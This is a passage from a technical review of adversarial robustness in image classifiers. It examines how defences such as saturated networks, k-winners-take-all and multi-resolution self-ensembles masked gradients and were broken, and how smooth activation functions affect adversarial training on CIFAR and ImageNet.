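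To imitate this, Nayebi and Ganguli kept the usual activation functions and changed where on the curve the units operate. A sigmoid is steep around zero but almost flat for large positive or negative sums, where the unit is said to be saturated. ReLU is flat for negative sums. They added a penalty to the training loss,

λ Σ φ(h),

where the sum runs over every unit in every layer, h is the unit's weighted sum, and φ is small when the unit is on a flat part of its curve. For ReLU, φ(h) = max(0, h). For a sigmoid σ, it is the slope σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), which is 0.25 at h = 0 and about 0.00005 at h = 10. The weight λ started at zero and rose gradually during training.

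On MNIST, against FGSM with ε = 0.25, the penalty raised the accuracy of a sigmoid network from 0% to 94.43% and that of a convolutional network from 5.62% to 98.45%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Adversarial training with FGSM reached only 81.71% and 83.83%, respectively.

Nayebi and Ganguli also tried altering images over many steps to make networks classify them as a chosen wrong digit. This usually took fewer than ten steps on ordinary networks, but in several cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, it failed on the saturated network even when the attack ran for up to 30 million steps. They took this as further evidence of robustness, but the attack had no limit on how far it could change the image. It could in principle have replaced the 3 with a real 7, which the network would almost certainly have recognised, so its failure pointed to a problem with the attack.

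Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained their own networks with the saturation penalty and inspected the gradients of the sigmoid version. More than 98% of the entries were exactly zero, and the rest were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero. FGSM moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so it left those images unchanged, and the "robust accuracy" was mostly accuracy on clean images.

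Rounding can make a gradient exactly zero, as it did in distilled networks. If a unit's weighted sum is 50, the computer stores the sigmoid's output as exactly 1, so the slope σ(1 − σ) comes out as exactly 0. Dividing the sum by 10 keeps the output close to 1, at 0.993, but raises the slope to 0.0066, which is a usable gradient.

Brendel and Bethge made the sigmoids less steep in this way when computing the gradient, then tested the altered images on the original saturated network. In the ReLU network it was the softmax that had saturated, so they scaled down the scores entering it, much as an attacker can with a distilled network. Accuracy collapsed in both cases:

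| Network | Clean images | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with a stable gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary training | 98% | 2.5% | – |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary training | 98.7% | 0.2% | – |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original source code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would work on the original networks. But their versions resembled the originals in clean accuracy, resistance to ordinary FGSM, and the distribution of weights and activations. A very different result on the originals would be surprising, especially since a single-step attack was enough to fool their versions.

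One of Nayebi and Ganguli's arguments does not depend on gradients. Their saturated networks had a few large weights and many close to zero. Concentrating the weights reduces the sum of their absolute values, which limits how far an ℓ∞ attack can move a linear unit's output. For example, 100 weights of 0.1 and a single weight of 1 both have a Euclidean length of 1, but their absolute values add up to 10 and 1 respectively. In simulated linear classifiers, replacing normally distributed weights with more concentrated ones raised the change needed to fool them, relative to the strength of the input, by almost 40%. Concentrating the weights can therefore help resist an ℓ∞ attack, but the retest suggests that it gave the saturated networks little protection.

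### Seven of nine defences

Hidden gradients were common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but none had a proof of this. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

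Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way a defence is designed. They found three sources of it:

- operations that have no gradient, or that make it numerically unstable
- randomness when the network runs
- very long chains of computation, along which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, was meant to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column of a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. A small change to a pixel therefore either leaves the row unchanged or abruptly flips a digit, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

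Buckman and colleagues reported that thermometer encoding, without adversarial training, gave 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding normally but treated each step as a ramp when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 0% at the same budget and to 1% at about half of it, which was no better than an ordinary network. Making the input highly nonlinear had not prevented attacks from finding adversarial examples.

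Another of the seven, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some units in each layer every time the network runs. Its original evaluation used only attacks that take a single gradient step. A gradient computed from one run reflects only the units that were on, and the next run uses different ones. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten runs at each step, and also fixed a numerical instability, reduced accuracy to 0%.

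Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- A single-step attack works better than a repeated one.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients works better than one that uses them.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Allowing a larger change does not make the attack more successful.

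The saturated networks had shown the third sign when the attack on the 3 failed after millions of steps. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their own gradient attack, but adversarial examples transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67%. These checks can expose a weak test, but a defence may pass all of them and still mask its gradients.

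### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, knew of these failures and tried to make the gradient harder to recover. They asked whether adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated", so they claimed only to stop attackers from finding these examples, not to remove them.

The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) activation function keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. If several values tie for last place, it keeps the ones that come first in the layer. The designer chooses a sparsity ratio γ, and for a layer with N values, k is γN rounded down. In a convolutional network, the function selects the k largest values across all of a layer's channels and positions.

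Suppose a layer has five units with values 3.0, 1.2, 2.0, −0.5 and 1.99, and k = 2. The function passes on

3.0, 0, 2.0, 0, 0.

If an attacker changes the image so that the last value rises from 1.99 to 2.01, the function instead passes on

3.0, 0, 0, 0, 2.01.

If a unit in the next layer gives the third value a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of −1, its sum drops by 4.01. With ReLU, the same change would have lowered the sum by only 0.02. The jump also can't be predicted from the gradient, because the fifth unit's output is zero until its value is large enough to be kept, and until then the derivative with respect to that value is zero too.

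A deep network has many such jumps, and a change of winners in an early layer can change the winners in every later one. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even a small change in the direction of the input is very likely to change the set of winners. The input space therefore splits into many small regions, and the network is linear within each region but can jump at the border.

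Training also follows gradients, but Xiao and colleagues argued that such a network can still learn because different training images activate largely different sets of units in a wide layer. Training can therefore adjust the weights for one image without much disturbing the others. The loss also adds up the results for many images, so a jump for any one image has little effect on the total. Training slowed when γ was 0.2 or less, so for those networks they started with a larger γ and lowered it in small steps, with two more passes through the data after each step.

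They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues later attacked the released k-WTA networks with γ = 0.1, the setting with the best reported results:

| Activation and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy in the original tests | Robust accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary | 92.9% | 0.0% | – |
| k-WTA, ordinary | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
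| ReLU, adversarial | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
| k-WTA, adversarial | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted how the correct class's lead over the next class changed as they moved a short distance from an image. The lead stayed roughly constant between sudden jumps to new levels, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient at any point describes only the current level, not the jumps around it.

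The successful attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. This reduces the effect of individual jumps and reveals the general direction in which the loss rises nearby. Averaging helps the attacker for much the same reason that it helps training, so a network too jagged for an attacker to find an average direction might also be too jagged to train.

The adversarially trained k-WTA network fell furthest below its claimed accuracy. Its robust accuracy was almost zero in the retest, whereas adversarial training with ReLU had given 43.6% in the original tests. Adversarial training needs an attack that finds the network's mistakes, and k-WTA had disabled that attack during training too. Thermometer encoding had caused the same problem. The attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy with adversarial training from 80% to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that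 adversarial training gave without the encoding.

Xiao and colleagues checked whether adversarial examples transferred from a different kind of network beat direct attacks on k-WTA, as might be expected if k-WTA merely masked its gradients. The transferred examples did worse, leaving the ordinarily trained k-WTA network with 62.6% accuracy, while the best gradient attack left it with 13.1%. Tramèr and colleagues objected that transfer is often a weak attack, because two networks can differ greatly inside even when they share an architecture. Both kinds of attack were too weak, so comparing them could not reveal the masking.

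Transfer attacks are more informative when they are also run on an undefended network. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, did this for nine defences on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Their attacker could not see a network's weights but could use it to classify images. The attacker trained a second network to reproduce those classifications, made adversarial examples against it, and tried them on the original. In almost all cases, k-WTA did about as well as the undefended network or slightly worse. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the slight deficit on CIFAR-10 to lower clean accuracy, caused by differences in software. Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points on each dataset.

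The study included one other defence that changed the activation function, called error-correcting output codes. It replaces the softmax with a sigmoid-based function that matches the outputs to a code word for each class, and it combines several networks. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than no defence against every attacker except the one with only 1% of the training data. Tramèr and colleagues had already found a simpler fault in its code, which passed the outputs through log(exp(y)). This step should return y unchanged, but it made the gradients numerically unstable. Once the step was removed, attacks broke the defence.

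On CIFAR-10, the two exceptions to the pattern were defences that can reject suspicious images. One of them, The Odds are Odd, improved accuracy by up to 31.9 points in this test. Tramèr and colleagues had already fooled it every time without triggering its detector, using an attack with full access to the network. The defence may therefore make attacks harder for someone who cannot see inside the network, but it does not remove the adversarial examples.

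Most of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied turned out to be no more robust than the networks they were meant to improve, though the researchers cautioned that some versions of the underlying ideas might still help. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, and Athalye and colleagues looked at a single conference, so neither result can be used to estimate the failure rate of all published defences. But given both studies, high robust accuracy under standard attacks is weak evidence that a new design works.

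### The multi-resolution self-ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, changed both the network's input and the way it reaches an answer. They drew on human vision, in which the eye constantly makes small movements and sees an object at varying sharpness. Their network takes each CIFAR image at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels. They enlarged the smaller versions back to full size and stacked them with the original, which gives 12 channels instead of three. They also added random noise to each version, shifted it by up to three pixels, and slightly changed its contrast and colour.

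The other part of the design uses the network's inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer to get a separate prediction from each one. They found that an attack on the final prediction barely affected most of the earlier layers. If an attack made the network classify a dog as a car, the middle layers still mostly represented a dog. Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on late ones. They therefore combined the predictions from several layers into a "self-ensemble".

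An ordinary average would let an attacker win by making one layer extremely confident. Suppose three classifiers give these scores:

| Classifier | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C, under attack | 0 | 20 |

Averaging gives 1.7 for dog and 7.3 for car, so the attack succeeds. The proposed method, CrossMax, first subtracts each classifier's highest score from all of its scores. The dog scores become 0, 0 and −20, and the car scores become −2, −1 and 0. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the classifiers, which changes nothing here because both of those scores are already 0. Finally, it takes the median for each class, which is 0 for dog and −1 for car, so the answer is still dog. For the self-ensemble, whose early layers are less accurate, CrossMax takes the third-highest score instead of the median.

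Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a ResNet-152 already trained on a large set of photographs and trained it further on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They then used the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, with a budget of 8/255. None of these networks had adversarial training:

| Design | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
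|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions | 89.17% | 41.44% | 65.70% | 25.00% |
| Self-ensemble | 87.14% | 53.12% | 65.71% | 46.29% |
| Three self-ensembles combined | 90.20% | 71.88% | 67.71% | 48.16% |

The best adversarially trained networks on a public leaderboard had accuracies under attack of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. If Fort and Lakshminarayanan's results were right, their redesigned network had matched years of work on adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and surpassed it on CIFAR-100. They also found the results believable because attacks on their network produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, instead of the usual faint noise.

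The original results already gave reasons for doubt. The 71.88% was measured on only 128 images, so its standard error is about four points. The paper also lists accuracies after the individual attacks that are lower than its headline figures. For the best CIFAR-100 network, these were 40.63% and 37.32%, while the headline figure was 48.16%. The gap may come from the network's randomness, since an image that fools the network once may not fool it again when the noise and shifts change.

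CrossMax can also make the gradient less informative. In the example above, the median score for car comes from classifier B alone, so its gradient shows how to fool B but not A. As the attack proceeds, a different classifier may supply the median, which changes the useful direction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan regarded this as an advantage. But an attacker who knows the design can compute gradients from a smoother combination of the classifiers, average them over many random draws, then test the resulting image on the real network.

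Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiments on CrossMax do not settle whether it adds robustness or hides the gradient. With ten separately trained ResNet-18 networks and a perturbation budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 22% with both subtractions in the stated order, 4% with neither, and 0% with the order reversed. The networks were the same each time, so the higher accuracy could mean either that an attacker must fool more of them or that the standard attack has more trouble finding a way to fool them. After similar tests on the self-ensemble, they judged accidental gradient masking very unlikely.

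Jie Zhang, Carlini, Tramèr and a colleague retested the design later in 2024 and disagreed. They found that its randomness and its method of combining answers masked the gradients, and reported that adaptive attacks sharply reduced its robust accuracy. In January 2025 Fort replied that their attack had exceeded the perturbation limit, and argued that the network kept some robustness when the attack stayed within it.

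An image changed by more than 8/255 is not evidence of how robust a network is at 8/255, so Fort's objection undermines the retest's first estimate of how far accuracy fell. It does not show that the original figures of 72% and 48% were right, because those depend on whether the standard attack could find the adversarial examples within the budget. Fort's reply also defended a more modest claim than the original paper did, since a network can keep some robustness and still be much less robust than the best adversarially trained ones. The two sides now disagree mostly about how much robustness the design provides, and neither presents it as a solution to adversarial examples. Fort also co-wrote, with Ganguli, the 2026 paper by Salvatore and colleagues that found no strong defence that works universally.

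## Changing the activation function during adversarial training

Some researchers have changed the activation function to give adversarial training better gradients, whereas the designers of k-winners-take-all changed it to hide useful ones. These researchers still train their networks on adversarial examples, so their experiments measure how much the activation function adds to a defence that already partly works.

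### Why ReLU's kink might matter

ReLU's slope jumps at zero, from 0 for negative sums to 1 for positive ones. Adversarial training uses gradients both to find adversarial examples and to update the weights, so a misleading slope can harm both steps.

If a unit's weighted sum is −0.01, ReLU's slope there is 0, so the gradient implies that no change to the image could affect the unit, although raising the sum by 0.05 would switch it on. An attack with many small steps can correct this kind of error when it recomputes the gradient, but a single-step attack computes the gradient only once.

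Three smooth functions often replace ReLU:

- Softplus is (1/β) · ln(1 + exp(βx)), where β sets how sharply it bends. Its slope is sigmoid(βx), which for β = 10 is about 0.48 at a sum of −0.01.
- SiLU, also known as Swish, is x · sigmoid(x).
- GELU is x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below x.

All three are close to ReLU when the sum is far from zero in either direction.

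### Smooth adversarial training

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, tested smooth activation functions on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained ResNet-50 networks against single-step PGD, which is FGSM from a random starting point, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. This is the fastest form of adversarial training, taking about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training. They then tested the networks against 200-step PGD with the same budget.

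Their first experiment kept ReLU in the network but substituted the slope of softplus (β = 10) when computing gradients. They did this separately for the two uses of the gradient:

| Where the softplus slope replaced ReLU's | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Finding adversarial examples | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

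All four networks use plain ReLU when they classify an image, so they have the same architecture, and the gain of 3.9 percentage points comes entirely from training. A ResNet-50 with ReLU can therefore be that robust, but training with ReLU's own gradients produced less robust weights.

More computation was much less effective than better gradients at improving robustness. Training against two PGD steps instead of one raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. Training for twice as long raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

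Xie and colleagues then used smooth functions both to compute gradients and to classify images. Softplus with β = 10 reached 38.7% robust accuracy. SiLU did best, with 42.3% robust accuracy and 69.7% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 9.3 points higher than ReLU's without extra computation, and also higher than the 39.4% reached by a ReLU network three times as deep.

SiLU and softplus also differ from ReLU in responding to negative sums. To separate this effect from smoothness, the researchers built a function that is zero for negative sums, like ReLU, but whose slope for positive sums increases gradually from zero instead of being fixed. It reached 40.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on responding to negative sums.

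They also tested ELU, which returns x for positive sums and α(exp(x) − 1) for negative ones. Its slope is α just below zero and 1 above it, so it is smooth only when α = 1. Robust accuracy fell from 41.1% at α = 1 to 33.2% at α = 2. CELU, a variant that is smooth for every α, lost only 0.5 points over the same range. Raising α also makes ELU steeper for small negative sums than for positive ones, so the kink was not the only change, but the result is consistent with the kink reducing robust accuracy.

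Gradient masking probably doesn't explain these gains, since a smooth function should make gradient-based attacks easier. The SiLU network's accuracy fell from 48.7% under 5 steps of PGD to 42.7% under 50, then levelled off at 42.3% under 200. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack fooled the network completely, as expected if its gradients are not masked.

The functions' ranking on ImageNet did not hold on CIFAR-10. On ResNet-18 networks tested with AutoAttack, softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU beat it by 0.7. SiLU, the best function on ImageNet, did significantly worse than ReLU. It also had a higher training error, so it made the network harder to fit. Xie and colleagues suspected that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is very sensitive to its settings, and left the search for better settings to future work.

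### The gain with a stronger training attack

Smoothness may matter most when the training attack is weak. For comparison, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained against a stronger attack, ten steps of PGD, in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They used a wide residual network, WRN-28-10, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They tested robustness with the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack and a third attack that targets each wrong class in turn.

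Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points. The gain was 1.13 points when the training set included 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier. The other smooth functions did not help consistently, and their ranking changed between the two training sets. Gowal and colleagues concluded that smoothness does not necessarily improve robustness and that ReLU remains a good choice.

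They also measured how much robust accuracy varies by chance. Ten ReLU networks trained with the same settings scored 50.80 ± 0.23% without the additional images and 58.41 ± 0.25% with them. The SiLU gains are about 3.5 and 4.5 times these spreads, so they are probably real. They may be slightly too high, because SiLU was the best of several functions, and choosing the best of several noisy results tends to favor lucky ones.

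The strength of the training attack mattered far more than the activation function. A ReLU network reached 33.48% when trained against one PGD step and 50.80% when trained against ten. This supports the idea that smooth functions mainly make up for weak training attacks, but the evidence is mixed. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 experiments differ in both data and network, and Xie and colleagues also used a single-step attack on CIFAR-10, where SiLU made the results worse.

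### Curvature and robust overfitting

Smooth functions can bend gently or sharply, as measured by the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes. For softplus, the slope is s = sigmoid(βx) and the second derivative is βs(1 − s). This is largest at x = 0, where s is one half, so the maximum is β/4. The maximum is 0.5 for SiLU and about 0.8 for GELU. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, so its second derivative there is effectively infinite.

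In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) connected curvature to robust overfitting, the late decline in robust accuracy on test images during adversarial training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD and tested them against 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. The networks used ReLU, SiLU, GELU, Mish (x · tanh(ln(1 + exp(x)))) or LiSHT (x · tanh(x)). The second derivative at zero is 0.64 for Mish and 2 for LiSHT.

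| Activation | Second derivative at zero | Training images, end of training | Test images, end of training | Test images, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.00% | 49.18% | 49.62% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
| ReLU | infinite | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |

The gap in robust accuracy between training and test images was 7 points with SiLU, compared with 33 with ReLU. Robust accuracy fell 0.5 points from the best checkpoint with SiLU and 1.8 points with ReLU. But SiLU narrowed the gap by fitting the training images less well. It did not make the network more robust on test images, and the ReLU network was more robust when each was at its best checkpoint.

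Low curvature was more useful on CIFAR-100. At the end of training, the SiLU network had a robust accuracy of 24.29% and the ReLU network 18.81%. Early stopping nearly eliminated this difference, with the best checkpoints reaching 25.82% for SiLU and 25.91% for ReLU, so low curvature had much the same effect on robust accuracy as early stopping. At those checkpoints, the SiLU network was about one percentage point more accurate on clean images.

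A kink by itself does not cause the overfitting. Singla and colleagues also tested leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by k instead of setting them to zero and has a kink whenever k is not 1. With k = 0.5, the gap was only 4 points, and robust accuracy on test images was 48.71%. Leaky ReLU with k = 0.5 and SiLU are both closer to a straight line than ReLU, which may be why they limit how closely a network fits its training images.

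The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect low curvature to help. Suppose a network's score is 1 short of the decision boundary and initially rises by 1 per unit of distance in the most harmful direction. If the score rises in a straight line, the attacker must move 1 unit. If the score curves upwards with a second derivative of 4, the attacker reaches the boundary after 0.5 units, because 0.5 + ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 1. A network's output tends to curve more when its activation function does, and the experiments confirmed this. However, the argument keeps the starting score and slope fixed, but training with a different activation function changes them too. That may be why SiLU did not produce more robust networks.

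### A best range for curvature

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied curvature much more finely, using three families of functions with an adjustable sharpness β. The maximum second derivative is β/4 for softplus, β/2 for x · sigmoid(βx), a version of SiLU, and β for a third, more complicated function.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each value of β from 1 to 50 in each family and tested the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255. The three families gave quite different results at the same β but almost the same results at the same maximum second derivative, up to a value of about 15. Robust accuracy rose until the maximum second derivative reached about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, and then fell. The pattern was similar for a wider network, for CIFAR-100 and for two other methods of adversarial training.

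For softplus, a maximum second derivative between 4 and 10 means a β between 16 and 40. For x · sigmoid(βx), it means a β between 8 and 20. Ordinary SiLU, at 0.5, is far below the range. The main results were:

| Activation | Maximum second derivative | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ELU | 1 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
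| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| Softplus, β = 28 | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| x · sigmoid(14x) | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

The best function raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points over ReLU and clean accuracy by 2 points. Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so they did not measure random variation. But the third family reached 54.49% at the same curvature, and three separate runs came within 0.3 points of one another, which suggests that chance played a small part. Something besides curvature also matters, since ELU did much worse than GELU at nearly the same value.

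The functions in the best range are almost identical to ReLU. Softplus with β = 28 never differs from ReLU by more than ln(2)/28, or about 0.025. Such a small difference is unlikely to let a network represent much that a ReLU network can't, but the slope now changes gradually around zero instead of jumping. This fits the view that smooth functions help by improving the gradients.

The comparison with SiLU is even more direct, because x · sigmoid(14x) equals SiLU(14x)/14. Multiplying each unit's incoming weights and bias by 14 and dividing its outgoing weights by 14 turns a network that uses the sharper function into a SiLU network with exactly the same outputs. The two designs can therefore represent the same classifiers, with the same adversarial examples, yet training produced 48.08% with one and 54.79% with the other. The activation function changed which classifier training found, as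 implicit bias does in the theorems about trained networks.

Yu and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the curvature of the loss as individual weights change. Networks often generalise better when the loss is flat around their final weights, and in their experiments it was flattest when the activation's maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. But they measured this on networks that had not been adversarially trained. The measure also depends on the scale of the weights, so the rescaling just described would change it without changing the network's outputs.

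### Do the two curvature results conflict?

One paper favours low curvature and the other a fairly high value, but they measure different things. Singla and colleagues were mainly concerned with the gap between training and test images, whereas Yu and colleagues looked at robust accuracy on test images. The earlier paper contains an experiment on x · sigmoid(βx) that shows both effects at once:

| β | Maximum second derivative | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap |
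|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% | 1.8 points |
| 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.2 points |
| 2 | 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% | 20.1 points |
| 4 | 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% | 33.1 points |
| 10 | 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% | 38.6 points |

As β rises, the gap widens because robust accuracy improves much faster on the training images than on the test images. The network that is most robust on test images also overfits most by this measure. Its curvature of 5 lies inside the range that the 2026 study recommends, so the two papers agree where their experiments overlap.

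The studies differ on the size of the benefit. With early stopping, the function with β = 10 beat ReLU by only 0.33 points in the 2021 experiments, about a tenth of the gain that Yu and colleagues found at a similar curvature. Yu and colleagues used a different method of adversarial training, with stronger data augmentation, and a different test. No experiment shows which of these accounts for the smaller gain.

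The best range for the maximum second derivative may also be specific to CIFAR images. On ImageNet, SiLU, with a maximum of 0.5, did better than softplus with a maximum of 2.5. Even on CIFAR-10, SiLU did worse than ReLU on ResNet-18 in three studies but better on the larger network that Gowal and colleagues used.

### RCR-AF

Sharp softplus had already appeared in a function called RCR-AF, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, presented as a combination of the advantages of GELU and ReLU. The formula is

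(1/α) · ln(1 + exp(−αx)) + x,

with x first limited to the range from −γ/α to γ/α. Without that limit, the formula is just another way of writing softplus with sharpness α. The paper reports better robust accuracy than ReLU, GELU and SiLU under AutoAttack after adversarial training. The table of results from the 2026 study gives an estimate for the version without the limit: at a budget of 8/255, softplus with a sharpness of 28 gained 3.2 points over ReLU.

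The theoretical argument for RCR-AF uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. A lower value suggests less overfitting. If γ stays fixed, the paper's upper bound on this complexity falls as α rises, because the limit on x becomes tighter. This would favour ever larger α. But in the 2026 experiments, which used softplus without the limit, robust accuracy declined once the sharpness passed about 40.

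A drawback of the limit is that a unit stops responding to large sums. With the paper's γ of about 66.7, the cutoff is 2.4 when α is 28 and 0.67 when α is 100. Above the cutoff, the unit's slope is zero, as in the saturated networks that misled gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack partly guards against misleading results, but an adaptive attack that substitutes a nonzero slope above the cutoff would be a better test.

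### A comparison that favoured ReLU

In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) compared eleven activation functions on CIFAR-10 and concluded that ReLU was usually best. They trained a modified ResNet-18 on PGD examples and noisy images, with slightly softened labels. At a constant learning rate, robust accuracy was 67.96% with ReLU, 49.72% with Softplus, 38.85% with SiLU and 38.25% with GELU.

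When the learning rate decreased during training, as it usually does, ReLU's score fell to 50.67% and four other functions overtook it. Softplus scored highest, at 58.86%. Dang and colleagues still preferred ReLU because no other function beat it on both clean and robust accuracy.

The test was too weak to support a ranking. It used only FGSM, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The researchers also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25/255, to the altered images before classifying them. Noise three times as large as the perturbation limit can disrupt a carefully aligned perturbation unless the attack accounts for the noise.

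The results also varied a lot between runs. The paper reports two sets of results for ReLU under what appear to be the same settings, with scores of 65.41% and 67.96% at the constant learning rate and 55.95% and 50.67% at the decreasing one. In another experiment, with the training data split among ten devices, the network classified 66.23% of clean images correctly and 77% of images under PGD. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under a working attack should never be higher than clean accuracy.

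### How large the gains are

The ImageNet networks were trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, and the CIFAR-10 networks against perturbations of up to 8/255. Gains over ReLU are in percentage points of robust accuracy.

| Study | Data and network | Attack used for testing | Best alternative to ReLU | Gain | Random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | PGD, 200 steps | SiLU | 9.3 | Not given |
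| Xie and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | Softplus | 2.3 | Not given |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | Parts of AutoAttack and a targeted attack | SiLU | 0.8 | ±0.23 |
| Gowal and colleagues | The same, with additional images | The same | SiLU | 1.13 | ±0.25 |
| Singla and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, early stopping | PGD, 20 steps | x · sigmoid(10x) | 0.33 | Not given |
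| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | x · sigmoid(14x) | 3.4 | Not given |
| Dang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, constant learning rate | FGSM with added noise | Leaky ReLU with a random slope | −1.0 | 2.6 between two runs |
| Dang and colleagues | The same, decreasing learning rate | The same | Softplus | 8.2 | 5.3 between two runs |

If the other CIFAR-10 networks varied about as much as those of Gowal and colleagues, the gain of 0.33 points could easily be chance, but the gains of 2.3 and 3.4 points could not. Excluding the tests with added noise, a well-chosen activation function improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by roughly 1 to 3 points. The larger gain on ImageNet came with single-step training, and nobody in these studies repeated the ImageNet experiment with a stronger training attack.

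Adversarial training has a much larger effect than the choice of activation function. Without it, the ReLU network of Dang and colleagues kept 3.37% accuracy under FGSM. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 in the ImageNet study kept 16.9% under single-step PGD, and 12.9% when the attack used the slope of softplus. These figures overstate robustness because both attacks take only one step. The adversarially trained ReLU network in the ImageNet study had 48.7% accuracy under single-step PGD but 33.0% under 200 steps.

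These figures are for ReLU, so they do not show how a smooth activation function would perform without adversarial training. Min and Vidal's polynomial ReLU did raise measured robustness under ordinary training, but their end-to-end tests used handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the best network in these AutoAttack comparisons had both adversarial training and a carefully tuned activation function, and it still misclassified about 45% of the test images at the usual perturbation budget.

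## Comparing whole architectures under the same training

Besides the activation function, a network's designers choose the type of layers, their number and width, and whether to normalise the values that pass between them. These choices are harder to compare fairly than activation functions, because each kind of network is usually trained with its own method.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

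A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so a unit in an early layer responds to only a few neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention, which replaces each patch's values with a weighted average over all the patches, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. Because the average covers every patch, distant parts of the image can influence each other from the first layer.

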